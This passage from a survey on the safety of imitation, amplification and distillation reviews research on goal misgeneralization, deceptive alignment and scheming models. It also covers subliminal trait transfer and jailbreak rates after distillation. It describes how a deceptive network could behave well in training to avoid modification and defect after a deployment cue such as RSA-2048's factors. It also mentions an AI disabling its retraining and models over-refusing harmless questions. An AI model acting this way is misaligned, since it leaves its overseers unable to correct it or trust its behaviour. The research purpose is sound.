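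Yudkowsky also asked how fast the guarantee weakens as the imitation becomes less exact. He thought this depended on the kind of inexactness. A copy that behaved exactly like Christiano but was slightly less intelligent would keep much of the protection, while one that merely passed as human in conversation would give no assurance about anything its judges couldn't detect. Christiano replied that he did not consider perfect imitation plausible and was relying on other safeguards.

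### Inspecting the student

Amplification is mainly a way to produce a good training target. It doesn't by itself ensure that a student that matches the target shares its teacher's goals. As a safeguard, Christiano proposes letting the overseer inspect the student's internal state as well as its answers. The overseer is the amplified system, which should be more capable than the student, so it might notice if the student designed an action to have an undesirable side effect.

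Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, examines a version of amplification in which the amplified system inspects the student for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour whenever the training target changes, using tools for interpreting the network and inputs designed to provoke failures. (Another version adds the overseer's estimate of the risk to the training loss.) Inspecting at each change keeps the overseer at least as strong as any target the student has learned to imitate. But the student can become stronger than its targets if it finds a more compact way to do what they do, and even a weaker student might hide its goals successfully. Hubinger therefore suggests checking that the student chooses its answers by their closeness to the target and not by their consequences, a simpler property that would rule out deception.

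A mistake in this inspection can affect every later round, because a student that passes becomes part of the next overseer. Voting among copies of the student gives little protection, since they would all share the same hidden goal.

### Can designers pay for the drift?

In the online discussion of the cautious imitator, a critic objected that its theorem covers only one round of imitation and that a model could drift further in each round of amplification. Kosoy replied that repeated rounds are like imitating the teacher for longer, and that designers could compensate by making the imitator more cautious, with a downside that stays bounded. Cohen expected that the bounds for successive rounds could be chained together but agreed that they would grow.

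The existing theorem's limit on how much likelier a bad event can become weakens greatly over repeated rounds, because its exponent grows as the length of the run to the power 2/3. If six rounds are like a run 111,111 times as long, the exponent is about 2300 times larger. A smaller α, which means more caution, would raise it further. The guarantee for events that the teacher never causes weakens less, since it only requires the true policy to stay in the top set. The chance of losing that policy at some point in six rounds is at most the sum of six terms α/w, one for each round, where w is the prior weight of that round's teacher. But w probably shrinks as the teachers become more complicated. Kosoy accepted that after enough rounds the amplified system would be too complex to appear on the list of candidates, and here too she looked to infra-Bayesianism.

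AlphaZero suggests a less demanding condition. Its policy network only approximates the search, so each round of training loses some of what the search found, but the program still improves because the next search restores more than was lost. If the network overrates a position, the search explores the moves that follow from it and corrects the estimate. Christiano's scheme could likewise tolerate some loss of alignment in each distillation, provided that the next amplification more than makes up for it.

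AlphaZero, however, learns from the actual result of every game, and amplification has no such outside score. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a Go network whose moves improve when it runs for longer, but only up to a point. Training new networks to imitate its longer runs cannot take it past that point, because there is no outside measure of whether the moves are getting better. In amplification, H's judgment has to take the place of game results, so amplification can only restore what H can tell is missing. Even training on real results can leave weaknesses, such as KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones.

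### Experiments on repeated rounds

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested the scheme on five small algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path in a network of 64 points. A hand-written program played the part of H. In one problem, the student saw a permutation σ, which rearranges up to 64 items, and had to work out where an item x would be after σ had been applied k times, for k up to 63. H split the question in half:

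σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)).

H could look up σ(x), but the student had to learn everything else from its own earlier answers. A second network learned to imitate H and produced most of the student's training data, which added another layer of imitation.

The students learned all five problems almost as quickly as networks trained on the correct answers. H answered between 6,000 and 24,000 queries per problem, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. Accuracy fell with depth, since the student was always less accurate than the amplified system it imitated, and the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level than the student had been at the level below. In the permutation problem, each doubling of k takes two calls, so an added error of 1 per cent per level could grow to 31 per cent over the five levels. Training still worked on all five problems, so errors of this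 kind did not prevent learning at that scale.

Christiano and colleagues note that their experiments do not show whether people can divide up real tasks. H's method was also correct by construction, and the tests measured ordinary mistakes, so the results reveal little about rare dangerous answers or attempts to manipulate H.

Later experiments have tried parts of the scheme on language models. The multilingual safety experiment by Qin and colleagues is effectively a single round in which the amplification comes from extra context instead of a person and many model calls. *EnsemW2S* (2024) combines several weak models, token by token, to supervise a stronger one. The weak models train in repeated rounds on problems that people have labelled. Their combined supervision improves the strong model on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. This supports the idea that a group of weak models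 can be a useful teacher, but the reported gains are in performance, not in reducing rare failures.

Voting has worked over much longer sequences. The online note *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks* reports that MAKER, a system that takes votes among independent language model samples, completed a million steps without an error. If the steps are independent, the true error rate is probably below about three in a million per step. MAKER used amplification without distillation, and it could verify its answers with exact, deterministic checks. According to the note, correlated errors are the main obstacle when language models do the checking. People who delegate questions about policy or medicine would usually have to rely on such checkers.

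## Can a student agree with its teacher in training and pursue other goals afterwards?

Many different students can fit the same record of a teacher's behaviour. Suppose a teacher always chooses between two actions, and 20 kinds of situation never occur in the record. Then 2²⁰ (about a million) policies fit the record perfectly, but only one of them matches the teacher everywhere. Which one the engineers get depends on the network's architecture and on which solutions the training procedure tends to find first.

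If the situations missing from the training data are rare, adding more data covers them slowly. Suppose each sample has a one-in-a-million chance of containing a situation in which two students would act differently. Then 100,000 samples miss it with probability (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90 per cent, and it takes three million samples to reduce this to 5 per cent. The difference between the students may not matter much if the situation stays equally rare after deployment. But deployment can make it common, for example when a robot moves from a simulator to a real building. The bounds based on total variation or Hellinger distance then no longer apply, because they compare student and teacher in the same environment.

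In an unfamiliar situation, a student may act incompetently. It may also skilfully pursue a goal the teacher did not have, which can do more damage.

### Copying the wrong cue

A student can score well in training by relying on a cue that does not influence the teacher's actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can predict braking from the light. But when the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the light can't prompt it to start braking when a pedestrian steps out.

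De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the teacher's previous action to the student's input in several control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, students with the extra information predicted held-out teacher actions better but scored lower when they played. De Haan and colleagues also cite an earlier study of simulated driving, in which networks given the car's recent path predicted the teacher better than networks without it. When they drove, the networks given the path went about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

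To find out which inputs the teacher uses, "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" trains one network to act under every hypothesis about them, of which there are 2ⁿ for n inputs. Engineers then query the teacher in the situations where the network's actions differ most between hypotheses. This took far fewer queries than DAgger. The method suits a teacher that is a computer program, because engineers can construct an input with the brake light on and no pedestrian, then run the teacher on it.

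The confused driver fails to brake because it learned the wrong rule. It has no goal of its own, and its failure looks like incompetence.

### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that stay competent in new situations but pursue the wrong goal. These agents learned from rewards, not from a teacher. In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Another agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time.

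Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), also about reinforcement learning, presents a training method that does not require designers to know in advance which levels distinguish the true goal from a substitute. But the method must still be able to identify such levels and train on them with the correct reward. If every level available before deployment fits both goals, other assumptions may be necessary.

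Behaviour cloning faces the same ambiguity. On the original CoinRun levels, a teacher that pursues coins and a teacher that pursues the right-hand end of the level would produce almost the same demonstrations. Asking the teacher about the student's own runs would not help as long as the coin stays at the right-hand end. The teacher's answers on a few levels with the coin elsewhere would distinguish the two goals, but only if designers think of moving the coin.

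These experiments don't show that a network contains a goal. Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behaviour, asking whether the runs are better explained by an agent pursuing some reward or by a fixed policy with no goal. In CoinRun, the part of the system that chose actions and the part that estimated their value had even learned different substitutes for the coin.

### When training might produce an optimizer

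A network has an inner objective in a stronger sense if it searches among possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask when training would select such a network. Their simplest argument concerns varied tasks. Suppose there are N kinds of task, each needing a different policy, and training can supply P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of remaining options. Building a network that does x bits of search for itself on each task uses up f(x) of the P bits. Training divides the rest among the tasks, so the total for each task is

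(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If there are N kinds of task, one more bit of search is worthwhile when it takes fewer than N bits of training to build. If it takes 1000 bits, for example, the extra search is worthwhile once there are more than 1000 kinds of task. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, but it shows why a varied environment might favour a network that works out its actions over one that stores them. A search procedure can also represent complicated behaviour compactly. For example, a program that solves any maze may be shorter than the list of turns through one long maze.

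Training a student to copy a slow planner could either encourage or discourage internal search. The planner's behaviour is varied and comes from search, so a small internal search may be the most compact way to imitate it. But engineers want the student to be fast, and Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on computing time to discourage internal search. Ruoss and colleagues trained a grandmaster-level chess network with no built-in search, but we can't tell from its rating whether it learned to do some search internally.

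If the student does have an inner objective, that objective can differ from the intended one and still produce the right behaviour in training. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with cleaning robots. One robot's objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible, and it cleans well until it learns that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Another's objective is to minimise the amount of matter that exists, and it cleans because it wrongly predicts that this destroys the dirt. It will stop cleaning once it predicts this correctly, so improving its predictions makes its behaviour worse. The objective can also differ because the network is too small to represent the intended one exactly and pursues an approximation.

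### Agreeing in order to avoid correction

In these examples, the robots don't know that anyone is training them. Hubinger and colleagues also describe deceptive alignment, in which a network behaves as its training rewards because it expects training to change its objective otherwise. They give three conditions:

- The network's objective extends beyond the next update of its weights.
- The network understands that training selects it for a particular kind of behaviour and has some idea what that behaviour is.
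- It expects the threat of modification to end eventually.

They illustrate the incentive with a small grid. Training rewards reaching corner A, but the network wants to reach corner B in as many episodes as possible, across two training episodes and three deployment episodes. If it goes to B in a training episode, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training episodes, it keeps its objective and can reach B in all three deployment episodes.

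Distillation rewards a student for behaving like its teacher. A deceptive student would therefore have to predict the teacher well, and its divergence from the teacher on the training distribution could be zero. It would depart from the teacher when it detected a sign that training was over, such as an unusually long run or a real camera image after years of simulated ones. Hubinger and colleagues also mention the factors of RSA-2048, a number too large to factorize with present methods, as a possible sign. Ordinary test data could not catch a student that waited for those factors, because nobody could include them in a test.

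Whether training would produce such a student may depend on which of two things happens first. Training could change the network's inner objective until it matches the intended one, or the network could learn to predict what training rewards while its own objective still differs. In the second case, its objective stops affecting its behaviour in training, so training puts little pressure on that objective to change. A deceptive network wastes some computation looking for chances to defect, which makes training less likely to produce one. But it may be simpler to represent, because it can work out the training target from its surroundings instead of storing a full description. Hubinger and colleagues describe their analysis as speculative and said in 2019 that no existing system was a dangerous optimizer of this kind.

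### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced network trained to imitate people would very probably not take control of humanity and cause its extinction. No human has ever gained total control over everyone else, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A network that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, whereas an advanced imitator should be a good one. Cohen and Hutter therefore think that anyone who claims otherwise needs an unusually careful argument, and they answer six. Five of them are as follows:

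- Yudkowsky suggested that accurate prediction requires decisions about what to think about, and that a goal-directed part of the network that makes these decisions might seize resources in order to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part's choices have only ever affected a computation. A model in which they affect nothing else fits its experience and is simpler, so it would have no reason to act on the outside world.
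- Christiano raised the possibility of malign programs among a predictor's hypotheses, such as the simulated aliens that the cautious imitator has to guard against. Cohen and Hutter reply that such beings would need a way to choose which world to imitate. A hypothesis that uses the same method of choice without the beings is simpler.
- David Krueger, an AI researcher, argued that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a human would". Cohen and Hutter answer that the rule has to fit all the data, and that no human has ever pursued a goal by first taking over the world.
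- The writer Gwern Branwen imagined a network that takes itself for an AI in a story about AI takeover. A human author can describe a takeover, Cohen and Hutter reply, but cannot write a plan that would work.
- Yudkowsky also pointed out that a network that can simulate human planning must contain a planner. But working out which emails would get a factory built doesn't send the emails, and Cohen and Hutter see no reason why the network would carry out the plan.

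The sixth argument concerns deceptive alignment. Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues' examples involve reinforcement learning, not imitation. They also doubt that an imitator would form the beliefs needed for deception, since a part of the network that exists to improve the current prediction can do so without modeling a world that continues after the next update.

Cohen and Hutter also object that a deceptive part of the network could not stop training from changing it. During training, it helps only by approving the output of whatever part of the network predicts the human. A constant "yes" would do this just as well, so training should put the deceptive part's weights to better use. Many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step. A weight that shrinks by one part in 100,000 per step halves in about 69,000 steps if nothing else maintains it. Hubinger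 and colleagues had allowed for random drift and for penalties on complexity or computing time, but they otherwise expected a deceptive network's objective to stay fixed. Cohen and Hutter concede that their objection is harder to make for architectures in which the same weights serve both the deceptive part and the predictor, but they think a more careful version still works.

Much of this reassurance depends on the teacher being human. If the teacher is an idealized planner, "achieve X optimally" may correctly describe its behaviour, and its plans may work. Cohen and Hutter regard competent long-term planners as a likely extinction risk under plausible conditions. A student that faithfully imitates such a planner is therefore only as safe as the theorem guarantees the planner to be.

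Their claim about the student's beliefs also fits behaviour cloning better than DAgger or on-policy distillation, because in those two methods the student gets evidence that its choices have effects beyond the current computation. The basic argument depends on the student imitating the teacher well in every situation that matters, which a low average error does not ensure.

### Retraining and the errors that matter

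Christiano considers deceptive alignment a serious possibility, but in an online exchange with Yudkowsky he was less worried about unfamiliar inputs in themselves, because developers can retrain the network on new situations as they arise. He thought the evidence was consistent with neural networks achieving something like an online regret bound, which limits how much worse a continually trained learner does in total than the best fixed model in hindsight.

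If the number of errors that such a bound allows grows as the square root of the number of decisions, a network could make about 1000 errors in its first million decisions. Developers can accept this if each error does little harm and the next round of training corrects it, but not if one of the errors is a decision to disable the retraining. Christiano regards these few catastrophic errors as the hard part of the problem. He hopes to find a network that stays well clear of irreversible harm on every input, which might be much easier to learn than copying the intended behaviour exactly.

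Yudkowsky doubted that training would produce even this. He expected networks to match their target closely on most inputs and depart from it in strange ways on a few that look ordinary, as image classifiers do when someone alters a picture to fool them. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing would remove these departures. A powerful system also makes the problem worse, because its search for good plans produces unusual inputs. Christiano replied that developers would train the system on those inputs.

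Yudkowsky also thought that examples alone were unlikely to teach an agent to defer to human correction as it became more intelligent. He compared this to training a mind to believe that 51 is a prime number. Such a mind could exist, but almost everything else it learned about arithmetic would conflict with that belief.

Another participant questioned whether designers could separate avoiding catastrophes from the rest of the task. A large project consists of many small decisions, which may go wrong together even if none is catastrophic on its own. Christiano answered that he was trying to rule out a particular class of failures, not every way an AI could disappoint its users.

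In a separate online discussion of imitation, Hubinger took a position between these two. If developers train a network to imitate someone and know only that it behaves similarly, he would not consider it safe to amplify, because it has probably learned an objective that just happens to produce similar behaviour in training. But he thinks fairly simple and safe imitators exist. If a network's objective concerns only whether its own output matches the target, and not the state of the world, it has no incentive to acquire more computers to imitate better. He acknowledges that this leaves some technical problems, and developers would still need a training process that reliably finds such a network.

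### Copying a model that hides its aims

Developers may also have a capable teacher that they don't trust. For example, reinforcement learning might produce a language model that hides its aims and waits for a chance to act on them, which researchers call scheming. *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers training a weaker, trustworthy model to imitate such a model on carefully chosen tasks. The student might become a schemer itself or only learn to predict what a schemer would do.

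A schemer adapts its behaviour to the situation to achieve its goal, whereas a predictor produces whatever an agent like its teacher would probably do next. If the training data do not settle which agent that is, the predictor may in effect choose among several that behave identically on those data but differently elsewhere. Some of these agents will be worse at hiding their goals. If a tenth of them would take an obvious opportunity to misbehave, testers who staged 30 independent opportunities would have a 96 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. A single schemer that recognised the tests would pass them all.

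A predictor should also be easier to change. Redwood Research suggests briefly training it to imitate people or a weaker trusted model, then using a little reinforcement learning to recover the lost ability. The reinforcement learning might bring the scheming back, since the most capable behaviour the student has learned is the schemer's.

Distillation could fail to remove the scheming for three reasons. The teacher's answers might contain sabotage too subtle for reviewers to notice. Even harmless answers contain a lot of information about the network that produced them, so training might rebuild the same internal structure in the student. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a related effect, in which hidden traits pass between models that share base parameters even when the data is filtered. Training a capable enough model might also tend to produce a schemer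 whatever the data. Redwood Research rates distillation techniques as mildly to moderately promising but offers no experiment on this question.

The closest experimental evidence comes from models that misbehave openly. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful advice, makes it behave badly on many other subjects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this with goal misgeneralization as a case of models generalizing in unintended ways. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) used such models in distillation, where a student learns to imitate a teacher. A misaligned teacher raised the student's rate of misaligned behaviour, but not to the teacher's level. An aligned teacher brought a misaligned student's rate back to about the base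 model's average of 6.7 per cent, even on the kind of data that had caused the misalignment.

The experiment also varied which model wrote the responses and which acted as teacher. The student's pattern of misalignment followed the teacher, so filtering the responses would not have been enough to protect the student. However, these teachers were not hiding anything. Partial transfer could also mean either that the student acquired a weaker version of the teacher's disposition or that it learned to predict the teacher's answers imperfectly.

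Developers may benefit whether or not distilling a misaligned model transfers the misalignment. Redwood Research has since written about this "double bind", which *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) cites. If the misalignment doesn't transfer, developers get a capable student without it; if it does, they get a second model in which to look for evidence against the first. But a student that hides its aims as well as its teacher does would look the same in ordinary tests as one that didn't inherit them.

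## Which safety traits pass from teacher to student in language models?

The teachers in the experiments below are language models with no proven safety guarantees, so the results can show whether safe behaviour passes to a student on average, but not whether a guarantee would pass too. Most of the tests use between a hundred and a few thousand prompts, too few to measure rare failures.

### Training on a teacher's refusals

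One way to pass on safe behaviour is to train the student on a safe teacher's answers to harmful requests. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three open models on answers from a teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, to about 28,000 prompts in ten languages. They then tested the models on MultiJail, which covers four of those languages and six others. The table gives the jailbreak success rate, the percentage of test prompts that got an unsafe answer. The teacher's rate was 3.1 per cent.

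| Student | Before training | Trained on all answers | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |

Training on all the answers made every student less safe, although the effect on Llama-3-8B was not statistically significant across training runs with different random seeds. Three larger models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.85 to 8.43 percentage points.

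Zhang and colleagues suggest three causes. First, about a third of the teacher's answers were careful discussions of sensitive subjects that stopped short of anything harmful, rather than plain refusals or ordinary help. Like a planner's record of final choices, these answers leave out the judgement that made them safe, so the student may learn to engage with such requests without learning where to stop. Second, the student may exaggerate the teacher's own weaknesses. Third, narrow training may erase some of what the student already knew, an explanation supported by a drop of between 4.6 and 7.8 points in accuracy on school mathematics problems.

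The last column of the table shows a test of the first cause. Without the careful discussions, two of the students became safer than before training, and Gemma-2-2B lost less safety. The loss in mathematics remained. The safety results are encouraging, but the filtered data set was also smaller, so the students had less training in which to forget things. They may also have become more likely to refuse all requests, including harmless ones.

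Some of the increase in unsafe answers for Qwen3-8B is less worrying because most of its Swahili answers were unusable before training. Training made more of them intelligible, and the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount.

### Losing refusals on harmless tasks

Students can also become less likely to refuse harmful requests when the training data contain nothing harmful. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, distilled larger models into smaller ones from the same family, using a standard set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. Half of the loss came from reference answers and half from the forward KL divergence between teacher and student. None of the instructions was meant to call for a refusal, so the loss did little to preserve refusals in the student.

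The damage depended on the text format used in training. A chat template surrounds each message with markers that identify the speaker, while a plain format leaves them out. The researchers varied the format separately for teacher and student during training, but always tested with the chat template. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded in two test sets, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench.

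| Student's format | Teacher's format | LLaMA-3.2-3B, HarmBench | Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| Plain | Plain | 29.8 | 19.2 |
| Plain | Chat | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| Chat | Plain | 13.4 | 18.3 |
| Chat | Chat | 39.8 | 51.4 |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters most. Their results better support the view that the combination of teacher and student formats matters, since the chat template did little damage when only one of the two models used it. They report that the template's effect persists when training uses reverse KL divergence or a mixture of forward and reverse KL.

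Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even without a teacher. When the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on the reference answers alone, using the chat template, its rate on SORRY-Bench rose to 53.2 per cent, slightly more than with distillation. The same training raised LLaMA-3.2-3B's HarmBench rate to only 22.5 per cent, so the teacher seems to have added to the harm in that case. Plain formatting on both sides preserved refusals better than chat formatting on both sides, but the students improved less at following instructions.

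Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, show larger safety losses. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared these models with ordinary instruction-following versions. On HADES, a set of adversarial prompts, the ordinary models resisted 80 per cent of attacks, compared with 20 per cent for the distilled reasoning models.

Distillation can't be the only cause of these losses, because other ways of producing a reasoning model also caused damage. Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning raised a toxicity score from 17.7 to 41.9 per cent, the largest rise of any method. Reinforcement learning raised it to 31.4 per cent and caused the largest rise in stereotyped answers. The fine-tuned models also refused 83 per cent of harmless questions about ethics, compared with 0.5 per cent for the ordinary models, so a model can become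 both more toxic and more reluctant to answer.

Kini and colleagues found that models often showed larger losses in safety when their answers to safety-related prompts had moved further from the original model's, as measured by KL divergence. Engineers who distil into a model that already behaves safely may therefore want to measure its distance from its original version as well as from the teacher.

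### Traits that pass through unrelated data

So far the students have lost good habits. They can also pick up a teacher's bad ones from data that seem to have nothing to do with them. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Researchers give the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
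2. The teacher responds to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
3. The researchers fine-tune a student on these responses.
4. They ask the student about the trait. It may now prefer cats too.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about teachers and students that start from the same weights. Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how much each output on the training data changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The inner product of this direction with the teacher's change is

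Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student's first step therefore never moves it away from the teacher, whatever the training data. If the teacher acquired its trait through one small gradient step on some loss, the student's step doesn't raise that loss, ignoring higher-order terms.

Suppose a student has two weights, a and b, both starting at zero. Its fondness for cats is a, and its output on number sequences is 0.1a + b. The teacher starts out identical, but then its a rises by 1, which raises its number output by 0.1. Training the student to match this output exactly mostly changes b, but also raises a by about 0.01. If a student with a different initialization has the number output −0.1a + b, the same training lowers its a by about 0.01, making it slightly less fond of cats.

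The inequality doesn't determine how much of the trait passes on. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it also describes the first step near the shared starting point, and later steps may go in other directions. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested a whole training run. The network had ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student, which started from the same weights, learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It then recognised 55 per cent of digits on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

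On most training steps, the student's update pointed slightly towards better digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, while the student matched the three extra outputs as well as before. A student that had acquired the hidden skill and one that had not therefore diverged from the teacher by almost the same amount on the training data. Removing the component requires knowing which trait to look for, so the method would seldom work as a defence.

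A trait may pass from teacher to student through a simple internal feature. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) identified a single direction in the teacher's activations that represented its trait. Removing that direction while the teacher generated data prevented nearly all of the transfer, and adding it to an unbiased model produced some transfer.

### Is a shared starting point necessary?

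Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem suggesting that shared initialization was essential, and their failure to find the effect between unrelated models suggested the same. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it is essential because the student has to connect the same patterns in the data with the same traits as the teacher does.

More recent experiments show that a trait can pass even when teacher and student start from different weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave teachers a preference for an animal, using small language models from the Pythia and OLMo families. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students trained on the teacher's number sequences became more likely to name the animal than any control student was. Among those students, the median rise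 in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points. With different initial weights and a different order of training data, 19 per cent of students exceeded every control, and their median rise was 0.8 points. Some transfer occurred even between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

The preference transferred partly because it changed how often the teacher wrote particular numbers. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer between copies of the same model in three Pythia models, but at most 36 per cent in OLMo. On-policy distillation, in which the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities, transferred the preference in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and identical pairs had no consistent advantage. The teacher's probabilities can reveal its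 preference directly, because they include the probability of the animal's name even when the text never mentions it.

These are slight preferences in small models without instruction training, and some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after training so long that it harmed the students' general language ability. But the results show that using a different base model is not a complete defence.

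### Corrupted and mistaken teachers

A preference for cats is harmless, so König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured the transfer of a more serious fault. They weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by five different amounts and collected each weakened model's answers to harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these answers and tested it on 100 harmful requests. Their transfer ratio is

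(student's rate − control student's rate) / (weakened teacher's rate − normal teacher's rate),

where each rate is the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded.

The Llama and Qwen families behaved differently. When the Llama teacher failed on 45 per cent of requests, its student failed on 5 per cent, close to the control's 2 per cent. When the teacher failed on 94 per cent, the student failed on 25 per cent, a ratio of 0.25. Failure rates rose more steadily among the Qwen students, from 12 per cent with a teacher that failed on 23 per cent of requests to 60 per cent with one that failed on 92 per cent, and the ratio reached 0.61.

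With only 100 prompts, the 60 per cent figure is uncertain by about ten points either way. König and colleagues also didn't test whether randomly disturbing the teacher would have a similar effect. A ratio below 1 suggests that the damage would fade over repeated rounds of distillation if nothing else added to it, but they tested only one round.

A teacher's ordinary mistakes may also pass to its student more readily than its correct answers. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained over 4,000 networks on images, sounds and short texts. They compared students with control networks that had either no teacher or one whose answers carried no information. When distillation clearly made a student more like its teacher, agreement often rose more on inputs the teacher got wrong than on those it got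 right.

This may be partly because agreement had more room to rise on inputs that the teacher gets wrong. If a control already agrees with the teacher on 95 per cent of the inputs that the teacher gets right and 40 per cent of those it gets wrong, agreement can rise by at most 5 points on the first group but by 60 on the second. This is still a practical problem, because the student learns mistakes it would not have made on its own. Mason-Williams and colleagues also deliberately put an error into the teacher and found that students could reliably copy it.

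### Teachers that have no weights

A Bayesian agent or a planner that consists only of a program has no trained weights, so it can't share an initialization with its student. Cloud and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't apply to it, and neither harmful nor useful traits can pass by the route the theorem describes. A cautious language model might pass some of its caution to a copy of itself through unrelated examples, but an algorithm's caution has to appear in the actions or probabilities that the student trains on. Engineers therefore need to include situations in which the algorithm is cautious.

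Tang and colleagues' results do not rule out that traits pass more weakly through how often the teacher produces each output, which could also happen when the teacher is an algorithm. However, their teachers and students had all learned from human text and may have formed similar associations between numbers and animals. A planner has no such associations, and none of these experiments used a planner as a teacher.

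The initialization condition matters again when the teacher contains a network, as in AlphaZero and in repeated amplification and distillation. If engineers start every student from the same weights, a hidden trait in one could pass to its successors through answers that look harmless to a reviewer. Starting each student from fresh random weights should reduce this risk but may not eliminate it.

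A student's earlier training matters even if the teacher is purely an algorithm. For example, a pretrained language model that is taught to imitate a planner starts with knowledge and habits from its earlier training, and it may still have them even if it agrees closely with the planner.

### Distillation into fresh weights

Unlearning means training a model to lose a particular ability, but the ability often returns after a little further training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, investigated why with networks of about 100 million parameters. They trained one network on English and Korean, and another of the same design, the teacher, on English only. They then trained the bilingual network to match the teacher's outputs on text in both languages until the divergence between the two was close to zero. They did the same with a student that started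 from random weights.

Both students behaved almost exactly like the teacher. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the formerly bilingual student recovered the language quickly, while the student with random starting weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher. A similar arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division as the unwanted skills, gave the same pattern. Two students can therefore diverge from their teacher by nearly the same amount and still respond very differently to further training, which matters if their weights continue to change after deployment.

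Lee and colleagues turned the finding into a method in which engineers apply an ordinary unlearning technique to a model and then distil it into a network with random weights. The suppressed ability hardly appears in the teacher's outputs, so the student learns the remaining abilities but little of that one. Distillation made the suppressed ability much slower to relearn with all three unlearning techniques they tested. The method was less effective when the unlearning had worked poorly. One technique left the arithmetic teacher with only 62 per cent accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep and 6.8 per cent on those it was meant to lose, compared with 80 and 1.3 per cent for the best technique.

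Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computation. An alternative is to damage the unlearned model only partly, by shrinking its weights and adding noise, and then repair it by distillation. More damage makes the unlearning more robust, but the repair takes more computation. At its strongest setting, this method matched a model retrained without the unwanted data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computation and labels for only 0.01 per cent of the training data. It also helped on a benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

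Tang and colleagues' students acquired a preference without shared weights, but these students did not learn Korean. One likely reason is that conveying a slight preference takes far less information than conveying a language. Fresh weights probably protect better against hidden skills than against hidden inclinations.

### Distilling a safer version of the same model

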